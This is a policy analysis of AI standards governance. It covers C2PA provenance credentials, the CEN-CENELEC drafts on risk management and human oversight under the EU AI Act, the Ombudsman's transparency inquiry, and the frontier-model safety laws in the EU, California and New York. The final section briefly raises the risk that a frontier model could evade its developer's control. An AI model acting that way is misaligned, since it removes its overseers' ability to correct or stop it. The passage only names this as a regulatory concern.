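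These numbers don't measure how many credentials publishers delete, because most of the images probably never had one. Photographers and agencies have used ordinary photo metadata for decades, but in November only 9.9% of the images carried any IPTC metadata, and the crawler found none at 377 of the 477 publishers. IPTC's *About Metawatch* attributes the loss to both publishers and the delivery networks that process their images automatically. If most newsrooms lose captions and copyright notices when they publish images, they will probably lose credentials too.

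Social platforms did no better in a direct test. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, which adds Content Credentials to its output, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. One video is a small sample, and platforms may have improved since. But the test checked whether information about a signed file reached ordinary users, which a count of signed images doesn't measure. Several of the companies that run these platforms sit on C2PA's steering committee, but membership does not oblige them to display Content Credentials.

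### ISO and the labelling laws

C2PA edited version 2.1, released in September 2024, to prepare it for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In May 2025 Perry expected it to become an ISO standard that year, but in September C2PA still described its relationship with ISO only as a liaison. ISO approval matters mostly because laws and official codes tend to refer to recognised standards bodies, as the EU's Code of Practice does for opt-out protocols. C2PA had removed the training assertion from the specification eight months before version 2.1, so ISO approval of the core format would not cover it.

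Provenance data has a more direct role in laws on labelling AI output. A tool can record in a credential that an AI model generated an image, which is one way to provide the machine-readable mark that Article 50 of the AI Act requires. But Article 50 does not require social platforms to keep the mark when someone uploads the image, so an AI company could comply and users might never see a label.

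California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, addresses this gap. From August 2026 it requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they produce, and to offer a free tool that detects it. The tool may not reveal personal information about the user. Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification drew a similar line between how a file was made and who made it. From January 2027 large online platforms must check uploads for provenance data and tell users when it is there, and they may not knowingly remove it if keeping it is technically feasible. Separate requirements for camera makers begin in 2028.

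The platform rule covers data in a widely adopted format from an "established standards-setting body". C2PA calls itself a standards organisation and its format is the obvious candidate, but a platform trying to avoid the duty could dispute that C2PA is an established body or that its format is widely adopted. ISO approval would make that harder. The Act applies to search engines and to large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms. It does not cover a newspaper's website, which can still delete a photographer's credential when it resizes her picture.

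## Draft texts of the AI Act's harmonised standards

CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for high-risk AI at the request of the European Commission, which set out what the standards must contain. This gives them less freedom than C2PA's members, who decide for themselves what Content Credentials cover. The Commission sent its first request on 22 May 2023, over a year before the AI Act became law, so the drafters had to start from a proposal that was still changing. They had until April 2025 to finish, but in September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

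The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final Act. The new version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers the same ten areas and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after its adoption. That deadline was unrealistic, since none of the requested standards had reached public enquiry, when national bodies collect comments on a draft and vote on it. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, gives the deadline as August 2026. Only one standard, on quality management, was ready by then.

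Under the Commission's request, a standard may not contradict the Act's definitions, which prevail where the two differ. The drafters must bring in expertise on fundamental rights and data protection and, where applicable, include "objectively verifiable criteria" for checking compliance. But the Commission gave little guidance on some of the hardest subjects. In the two-sentence section on human oversight, it asks only for specifications that cover every element of Article 14. Another passage refers to that section for requirements on particular kinds of AI system, but the section contains none.

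### The main drafts

A finished European standard has a number beginning with "EN", and a draft has one beginning with "prEN".

| Subject | Document | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In force as a harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
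| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft dated May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Split off as a separate draft in 2026 |
| Datasets, and bias | Two drafts | Working drafts expected around the end of 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | One draft | Redrafting after a Commission review in late 2025 |
| Accuracy and robustness | One draft | Public enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | One draft | Public enquiry planned for February 2026 |

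The German dates come from *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), both from DIN, Germany's national standards body. Other countries' enquiries may have run on different dates. In September 2026, the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité reported 35 JTC 21 standards under development and 18 published. Of the five published documents it named as major, only EN 18286 was intended to become a harmonised standard.

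CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* confirms that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to be cited in the Official Journal.

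The quality management draft covers how a provider (the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name) organises its work, including who is responsible for testing and how it reports serious incidents. A provider could follow the draft well and still sell a system that nobody can supervise properly, because the requirements for the system itself are in other drafts. The legal benefit may also be smaller than the milestone suggests, because the Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, while quality management is in Article 17.

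The data and bias standards were much further behind. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the dataset project still needed more contributions. That draft is meant to define how to measure whether a dataset is representative, complete and correct. The bias draft would cover how to assess and treat bias, including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". (A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer.) The AI Act protects the people a system judges, so it is odd to start with what providers and deployers don't want. A company might accept a hiring tool that favours applicants without career breaks, even though many mothers would object to it. The word "including" means the final standard could still cover bias that only the applicants object to.

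The Commission can change a draft standard without writing any of it, as it did with the cybersecurity draft. In late 2025, officials reviewed a working draft and listed the improvements it needed before it could confer the presumption of conformity. The drafting team then began rewriting all of it. The Commission also told JTC 21 that it would assess every requested standard before public enquiry, so the drafters will hear its view before the public's.

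### Whose risk the standards manage

JTC 21's central dispute over content was whether to build on standards that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had already written or begun. European standards bodies normally prefer international standards, and the European Commission describes this as the usual approach. Reuse would also have saved time on a late project. Companies that sell worldwide have an interest in it too, because one set of procedures could then satisfy customers and regulators in many countries.

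ISO's management standards and the AI Act use the word "risk" differently. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on the objectives of the organisation using the standard. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year, most of whom never learn why. The provider expects to lose one €40,000 lawsuit a year, and fixing the tool would cost €300,000. If the provider managed only its own risk, it might reasonably leave the tool alone for now. Under the Act's definition of risk, the provider has to consider how likely and how serious the harm to applicants is, whether or not any of them sues.

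Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission about the problem in writing. It cited reports by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which had found important areas where the international work did not match the Act. In its January 2025 reply, the Commission agreed about ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management systems standard, saying it treats risk as organisational risk. It added that other international standards might still be suitable, partly because European experts had helped to write them.

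ISO/IEC 42001 asks organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society. But in a webinar, BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the standard with the quality management duties in Article 17 and found nothing in it on reporting serious incidents under the Act or communicating with the authorities. For some other duties, including data management, the standard offers controls that a company can leave out.

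JTC 21 had already decided not to develop its most important standards, those on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the committee declined because of "the specificities of the European context". The 2025 request then made it a rule that harmonised standards should not be based on international ones unless those are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

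The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), adopts the Act's approach to risk. It defines risk in terms of harm, follows product safety principles and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO 31000 appears in a one-page annex that contains no requirements.

ISO still supplies much of the technical material. It leads work on a logging standard, on evaluating systems that process language, and on statistical tests of neural network robustness. These subjects depend less on whose interests a company is protecting. National bodies were also asked to consider adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, although ETUC expected EN 18286 to support the Act. If ISO/IEC 42001 were adopted, a company could hold a certificate for a European AI management standard without having met the Act's requirements, and its customers might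 not notice the difference.

This dispute is good evidence that a majority of seats doesn't determine the text. Companies and consultancies had a strong presence in JTC 21, and many of them would have gained from reusing ISO's work. The Commission had no vote, but it could refuse to cite a standard, and the drafts match its position on the definition of risk.

### How much human oversight is enough

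Even with the definition of risk settled, the risk management draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and instead requires providers to set objective criteria for them. How much risk a provider accepts also affects human oversight, because human supervision is one way to reduce the risk that remains after the provider has designed and tested its system.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to the task must be able to:

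- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of the temptation to trust its output too readily, known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These measures must be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context of its use. The Act specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police, border and asylum work.

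The human oversight draft is meant to add detail to the general requirements of Article 14. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, and it applies to every sector. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. A surgeon may have a second to intervene and a recruiter a week. One document can hardly set a time that suits both, but it can require providers to work out how much time a supervisor needs.

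Suppose 600 people apply for a job, and a CV-sorting tool puts 30 forward and rejects the other 570, 20 of them by mistake. The recruiter needs five minutes to check each application.

| Rejections the recruiter checks | Time | Mistakes she can expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0 |
| 30, chosen at random | 2.5 hours | About 1 |
| All 570 | 47.5 hours | 20, if she never misses one |

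If she checks 30, there is about a one in three chance that she will see none of the mistakes and conclude that the tool works well. If she checks all 570, the employer saves little by using the tool. Article 14 doesn't choose between these options, and several people share the decision:

| Question | What the Act settles | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Can the recruiter overrule the tool? | She must be able to | The drafters can set requirements for the controls, and the provider designs them |
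| How many rejections should she check? | Oversight must fit the risk | The provider, in its instructions, and the employer, when it allocates her time |
| Is she qualified? | The employer must choose someone with the right competence, training and authority | The employer |
| When is the remaining risk low enough? | It must be acceptable | The provider, using criteria it sets itself |

The last row affects the others most. A provider whose criteria allow 20 mistaken rejections per 600 applicants may not need to recommend any checks. One whose criteria allow only five has to improve the tool or ask employers to spend many more hours checking.

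There is a reasonable case for leaving this to providers, because they know their own systems and a single limit for every sector would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. The draft also requires a management policy for setting the criteria, a process for updating them, and a file that records how the company managed its risks. An inspector can therefore compare what a company did with what it said it would do.

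The inspector would find it much harder to show that the criteria were too generous, because a provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is labelled "informative", meaning it gives guidance and contains no requirements. The European Ombudsman, whose inquiry into these standards began in 2025, notes that the drafters face "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The drafters have left one of these choices, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies.

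JTC 21 has also moved human oversight from one document to another. In December 2025, a single draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency, and it was due to enter public enquiry on 23 January 2026. In March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing by Serbia's standards institute, listed oversight and transparency together in a separate part. By August, oversight had its own draft, which entered public enquiry in Germany more than six months after the January date. The risk management draft depends on one other standard, which it calls "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but by then that document, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. The drafters can easily correct the reference, but a provider using the current text would look for the oversight requirements in the wrong place.

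ISO has also written guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was out for a vote until February 2026. Because it is guidance, a company can't fail to comply with it, and by itself it would give the authorities little to check. JTC 21's draft is more useful for checking compliance because it contains requirements.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

The committee's secretariat and the Commission explain the delays differently. The secretariat says in its slides that the subject is complex, that consensus takes time and that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Commission officials told the November 2025 plenary that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations are plausible. The working group on risk management had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on its draft, and new experts can submit more such requests as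 well as help to resolve them.

Normally, a working group agrees on a draft, and national bodies comment and vote on it during public enquiry. The working group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. In autumn 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC made three changes for the AI standards:

- On 30 September they stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry.
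- In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to hand six late drafts to small groups of already active experts.
- At the same meeting they allowed a draft to go straight to publication, without a formal vote, if the vote at public enquiry was positive.

CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests, and that public enquiry would remain open to everyone. They also had a duty to deliver on time, since companies were waiting for the standards. The Commission supported the changes. A small group can write a clear text faster than a committee of 200 people, most of whom write little of the text.

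ETUC reports that some experts in the working groups expressed concerns, and that the committee's chair responded with an implementation plan that took these into account. ETUC doesn't describe the concerns, but a likely one is that the "already active" requirement favours people whose employers pay them to attend every week. A consumer expert with half a day to spare would probably not qualify, and would see the text only when it was nearly finished.

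That would matter less if the expert could still change the draft during public enquiry. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith, who has taken part in JTC 21, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment at that stage. But CEN and CENELEC said that when a draft skips the formal vote, the comments will be dealt with in the next version of the standard. An organisation outside the drafting group could therefore make a sound objection and see no change in the version that the Commission cites. Companies would design their products around that version and then have good reason to oppose expensive changes in the next one.

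Each shortcut is defensible alone, but together they could exclude most participants from both stages at which they could have changed a text. The practice may turn out milder than the announcement, since the calendar presented a month later still included meetings to resolve comments, with strict time limits.

The results after a year were modest. CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026, but the two most important remaining drafts, on risk management and human oversight, were still in public enquiry that autumn. The one standard that had reached the Official Journal by then, on quality management, owed little to the small drafting groups. Its working group had unanimously agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, the first day of the meeting at which the boards adopted the shortcuts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*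 (2026), ANEC's experts had contributed to it from the beginning. This is only one case, and quality management is probably an easier subject than human oversight, but it shows that an ordinary working group could finish a standard.

### Later duties and the Commission's own power to write rules

Delays to the standards led the EU to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed tying the start of these duties to the availability of standards and other support. EU lawmakers settled on later dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose introduction cites the delayed standards. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that stand-alone systems, such as CV-sorting software, now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI built into products that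 already have their own EU safety rules has until August 2028.

The delay gave companies more time but left job applicants without the law's protection for another 16 months. It also hurt companies that wanted clear rules early, and there is no good evidence that anyone in JTC 21 slowed the work to cause it. Still, the committee in effect helped decide when a binding law would apply, even though the standards it writes are voluntary.

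The new dates still leave little time. EN 18286 was adopted 171 days after its public enquiry ended and took effect as a harmonised standard 94 days later. If the risk management draft moves at the same pace after the German enquiry ends, companies will be able to rely on it from early August 2027, four months before the duties begin. A difficult round of comments could easily delay it by four months.

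As an alternative to harmonised standards, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, which also give companies a presumption of conformity. It can do so only if the standards bodies reject its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable harmonised standard, and the Commission must not expect one to appear within a reasonable time.

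For human oversight, the missed deadline already meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet while a draft is in progress, because the Commission can hardly argue that no standard is on its way. For now the power is more useful as a threat, because members of JTC 21 who dislike a compromise know that if they block it for long enough, officials could write the rules without them.

Common specifications would make it clearer who was responsible for a choice such as the acceptable level of risk, since the Commission answers to the European Parliament and JTC 21 does not. Writing them would also require the technical knowledge that the Commission says is scarce. A provider could use another method if it showed that the method met the Act's requirements at least as well as the specifications do. If CEN and CENELEC later produced a harmonised standard and the Commission cited it, the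 Commission would have to repeal its specifications for the same requirements.

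## Court rulings and the Ombudsman's inquiry into European AI standards

JTC 21's members answer to the national standards bodies that appointed them, and no parliament votes on the standards they write. A company that follows those standards can gain a legal presumption that its AI system complies with EU law. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on such standards in two cases, one about crushed stone and the other mostly about toys. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that counted JTC 21's members, relied on both rulings in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration, but asked for more transparency.

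### Crushed stone in Dublin

James Elliott Construction laid crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell. The company repaired the building and sued Irish Asphalt, which had supplied the stone. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret that standard.

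In October 2016 the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a technical standard written by a private body, because the standard formed part of EU law. One reason was that EU legislation presumed that products following the standard met the legislation's requirements. Another was the Commission's control over the standard, because it had started the work, supervised it and published the reference that gave the standard its legal effect.

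The ruling did not make the standard compulsory. The Court also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was good enough under ordinary sales law. By the same reasoning, a job applicant who sues for discrimination should not lose merely because the hiring tool follows a harmonised standard. No court has tested this, because the AI Act's duties for such tools have not started to apply. The Court had no reason to ask who sat on the committee that wrote the stone standard.

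### Free access to toy standards

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org in the US and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three covered toy safety and the fourth a method of testing products for nickel. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

The Court of Justice overturned both decisions in March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and how it protects them. A parent can't check whether a toy meets the rules without reading the standard that contains the test. Companies could choose another way to comply, but this didn't change the outcome because the alternative was more burdensome.

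The judgment settled less than campaigners sometimes suggest. It concerned requests to the Commission under the EU's law on access to documents, so it did not order CEN's members to stop selling standards. The Court also did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards. In late 2024 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose texts many European standards reproduce, challenged the Commission's disclosure of such standards in the General Court.

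Among AI standards, the judgment matters most for EN 18286, which covers quality management. The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law, and it says a standard becomes part of EU law when its reference is published in the Official Journal. Under that reading, a charity has been able to request a free copy of EN 18286 since October 2026. It has no such right to the draft standard on human oversight, which it might still change.

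### The complaint and the questions

Corporate Europe Observatory had been pressing the Commission for months before complaining. It sent written questions in December 2024 and met officials in January 2025. In May it sent them a paper in which an outside lawyer argued that the drafting of harmonised standards must respect the rule of law. The same day it requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

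It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, before the Commission had answered that request. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise officials on new laws and policies.

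European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September with 13 questions, set out in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. Anjinho thought this "difficult to reconcile with recent case law", since the 2016 ruling requires "detailed monitoring" of their work. She asked how the Commission monitored this work, whether it had the expertise to judge a draft, and how it would deal with a deficient standard. She also asked to inspect the Commission's interim reviews and a list of JTC 21's members with their employers.

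### What the Commission said it controls

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It now acknowledged that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, but still held that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content.

| Stage | What the Commission can do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | Issue a request that sets subjects and conditions | The request |
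| During drafting | Send observers, receive a report every six months, comment on drafts | A newsletter, some web pages, and the draft at public enquiry |
| After drafting | Assess the standard and refuse to cite it | The citation, and the text on request |
| After citation | Keep, restrict or withdraw the reference if Parliament or a member state objects | The new decision |

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they may speak but not vote. Five belong to the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is applied, and the other two are less active. Seven people can explain the Act to a committee, but they would struggle to follow every argument in every working group.

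The Commission reviews drafts of AI standards with its own staff, although in other fields it often hires consultants to review drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, including some from its Joint Research Centre, reviewed every draft. They found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the scope of each standard, and how the standards fitted together. This review is better evidence of control than the number of observers, because the officials told the drafters what to fix while the texts could still change.

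The reviewers use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard should match the law, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain tests that others can repeat. The risk management draft may have trouble meeting the second criterion because it lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. The criteria the Commission describes apply only to the text, so a clear and accurate standard could pass even if one company's staff had written all of it.

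In its reply, the Commission lists its handbook on standardisation, the *Vademecum*, among the improvements it made after the James Elliott ruling, but the edition it cites dates from 2015, a year before the ruling.

#### Documents the Commission did not hold

In August 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the department in charge of AI did not receive JTC 21's agendas and minutes directly, and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The group did not ask the Commission to reconsider. JTC 21's papers are on an online platform that CEN and CENELEC control. Five officials from the AI Office unit can log in, but they can't see there who employs the experts.

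This answer may be correct under the law on access to documents, which covers documents an institution holds, but it is awkward coming from the body responsible for detailed monitoring. An official who hears seven delegates object to a clause has no list that would show whether they share an employer. The Commission can also get information when it wants to. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the papers the Commission supplied for inspection included documents and information it had obtained from the standards bodies.

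### Whether legal effect requires open drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that harmonised standards are law, that the public is entitled to openness about its laws, and that the drafting must therefore be open and balanced too. The rulings support the first two claims but do not extend to the third. Anjinho acknowledged this limit in April 2026, when she wrote that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked to meet the Commission to discuss them.

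The Commission answers that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites the finished version, so drafting papers can't be part of EU law. It also says it must withhold them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

A draft standard's lack of legal effect is not a good reason to withhold it. Bills also have no legal effect until a parliament adopts them, but the EU publishes them because people can influence a text only while it is unfinished. The commercial argument is reasonable for a nearly finished draft, which a company might use instead of buying the standard. It is much less convincing for minutes or a list of employers, which nobody would use in place of the standard.

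EU rules for the Commission's own technical decisions are a closer comparison. If the Commission wrote common specifications on human oversight under Article 41, it would have to submit the draft to a committee of national representatives. A public register lists such committees' agendas, summary records and voting results, and the authorities and organisations represented. JTC 21's standards can carry the same presumption of conformity, but its agendas, minutes and members' employers stay private. It is hard to see why a job applicant should be entitled to know less about how a standard was written than about how common specifications were.

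The standards bodies' best defence is that they are not legislatures. The Commission calls standardisation private, "market driven and consensus-based". Companies take part voluntarily, contribute knowledge that officials lack, and are the main users of the standards. On this view, the public is protected because lawmakers set the requirements beforehand and the Commission can reject the result. CEN and CENELEC add that they have done more to inform outsiders about AI standards than is usual for other standards, citing JTC 21's website and the trade unions' newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

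Control at the start and end of the process works well if the choices made in between are technical. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that the EU's system for product rules is based on the assumption that EU institutions make the political decisions and standards bodies make "purely technical" ones. That assumption holds for measuring the strength of crushed stone, but not for deciding how many applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject. Euronews (2025) reported the objection that standards were being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights.

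Under an older ruling, *Meroni* (1958), EU institutions may delegate clearly defined executive tasks to private bodies under supervision, but not broad discretion. Neither of the later rulings decided whether standards on fundamental rights exceed that limit. The risk management draft might also be an odd target for a legal challenge, because JTC 21 has left the main choice to the companies.

The case law does not yet require JTC 21 to meet in public or balance its membership. There is still a good argument that it should disclose more, because reviewing the finished text becomes a poorer substitute for knowing who argued for what as the drafters' discretion grows.

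### The Ombudsman's decision

Anjinho decided the case, 1974/2025/MIK, on 25 November 2026 and announced it two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the standards was "meaningful" and substantive, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation.

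She also stressed that the procedures for designing such measures should be transparent, because the measures play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and gave it several suggestions.

Both sides can quote parts of the Ombudsman's decision. It cleared the Commission, although the title of the European Ombudsman's announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), suggests a win for the complainant. The finding on substantive review deserves some weight because Anjinho had asked to inspect the interim reviews and did not have to rely on the Commission's description alone. But only one AI standard had completed the full procedure and reached the Official Journal by then.

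The Ombudsman's decision doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced, because her inquiries examine how EU institutions behave, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Her suggestions are not binding, even on the Commission. They are more likely to help people who want the next standardisation request or law to require more disclosure.

### What the remedies would change

Publishing experts' affiliations is the easiest remedy. The national bodies that appoint experts can ask for their employers, and three of these bodies already publish who sits on their own AI committees. With a list, people could count industry's share instead of guessing it, and members could see when several national delegates work for the same company. The Commission cited data protection when it declined to share lists of participants. That concern is a reason to publish only what is needed, such as employers and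 the number of people each one sends.

Such a list would reveal least about consultants. Suppose a consultant works 60 days a year for a cloud company and 10 for a hospital, and attends JTC 21 on days that neither pays for. The list would show only her own firm. A full client list would show both clients, but not whether she speaks for either. A more useful rule would make her declare who pays for her time on the committee and name any client that sells or uses high-risk AI. Consultancies would object that their contracts are confidential, and somebody would have to check the declarations, but the EU's lobbying register already asks consultancies to name clients.

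Making the minutes public would show which objections delayed a text. It might also push bargaining into private conversations. This happened to some extent at AIPREF, but outsiders could at least follow each change in its drafts.

The Commission rejected the idea of applying its expert-group rules to JTC 21. Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission argued that this would exclude companies that sell AI systems, depriving JTC 21 of expertise it needs. This is a sound objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but not to publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

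Funding works differently, because it helps people attend. The EU's average annual grants for all standardisation work, including AI, are:

| Organisation | Represents | Annual funding |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The total is about €4.2 million. ECOS, which mostly just follows the AI work, gets more than twice as much as ETUC, which leads the group on inclusiveness. The split may be sensible across all standards, but it poorly reflects who needs money for AI. A grant tied to JTC 21 would help more. Funding can pay for an expert's time, but it wouldn't give ANEC a vote. The Commission acknowledges that even funded groups struggle with long procedures, a shortage of skills and the way standards bodies are governed.

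### Replacing Regulation 1025/2012

The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation in October 2026 to replace the 2012 one. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal would:

- strengthen the duty of European and national bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities;
- add transparency and accountability requirements;
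- provide free access, through dedicated repositories, to standards developed under EU law;
- set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications;
- let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised.

A law could settle whether the Commission has the legal means to require more openness, a question Anjinho raised in April. Under such a law, the standards bodies could no longer treat disclosure purely as an internal matter. The effect depends on details that Parliament and the Council can still change, such as whether "transparency" covers employers and clients.

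The Commission also wants the proposal to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, which may conflict with the proposal's other aim. EN 18286 took less than three and a half years from the Commission's first request to its citation, despite the AI standards' reputation for lateness. When CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the remaining drafts in October 2025, they left fewer stages at which outsiders could change a text. A four-year target without protected time for comments could make such cuts normal.

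The Commission also wants companies to be able to use draft standards to help show that they comply. If they can, the Commission will find it harder to argue that drafts have no legal significance and can stay private.

Reactions so far reflect each group's own interests. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, and expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the small-business association SMEunited worries that the proposal would reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation.

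The new law will probably arrive too late for the main AI standards. The 2012 regulation took nearly 17 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, lawmakers would adopt its replacement around March 2028, three months after the AI Act's duties for CV-sorting software begin. Until then, the Commission can write disclosure conditions into its standardisation requests, but CEN and CENELEC can refuse those requests.

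## What this means for standards on frontier AI safety

The European standards on risk management and human oversight cover particular high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting CVs. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, raise other questions, including whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could itself evade its developer's control. Laws in the EU, California and New York refer to standards or best practice for these models, but they leave developers to decide most of what those terms require.

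### Where the law relies on standards

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to what such models can do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which also contains the robots.txt commitment, gives providers a voluntary way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory writes a framework explaining how it will test its models and respond to the risks it finds. Before putting a model on the market, the signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

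The chapter calls for "state-of-the-art" frameworks, evaluations and risk estimates. Signatories therefore have to do more as methods improve, but somebody has to judge which methods qualify. Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that address the same requirements, so a future ISO standard on testing could determine part of what the Code requires without anyone amending it.

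*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same list but requires the description to be "in detail". According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York copied these requirements from California.

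Neither law says which standards count. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and reports that firms are unsure which ones to follow. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for the report, and two members of Microsoft's standards staff advised the project. Both companies would gain from fewer conflicting rules, but developers have many standards to choose from even if the count is somewhat too high.

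California may also use standards to decide which developers its law covers. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, taking into account "widely accepted national and international standards". The current definition depends on computing power, so a developer that used less of it to train a very capable model could fall outside the law. If a standards body agreed on a better measure, it could influence who has to comply, although the legislature would still have to adopt the change.

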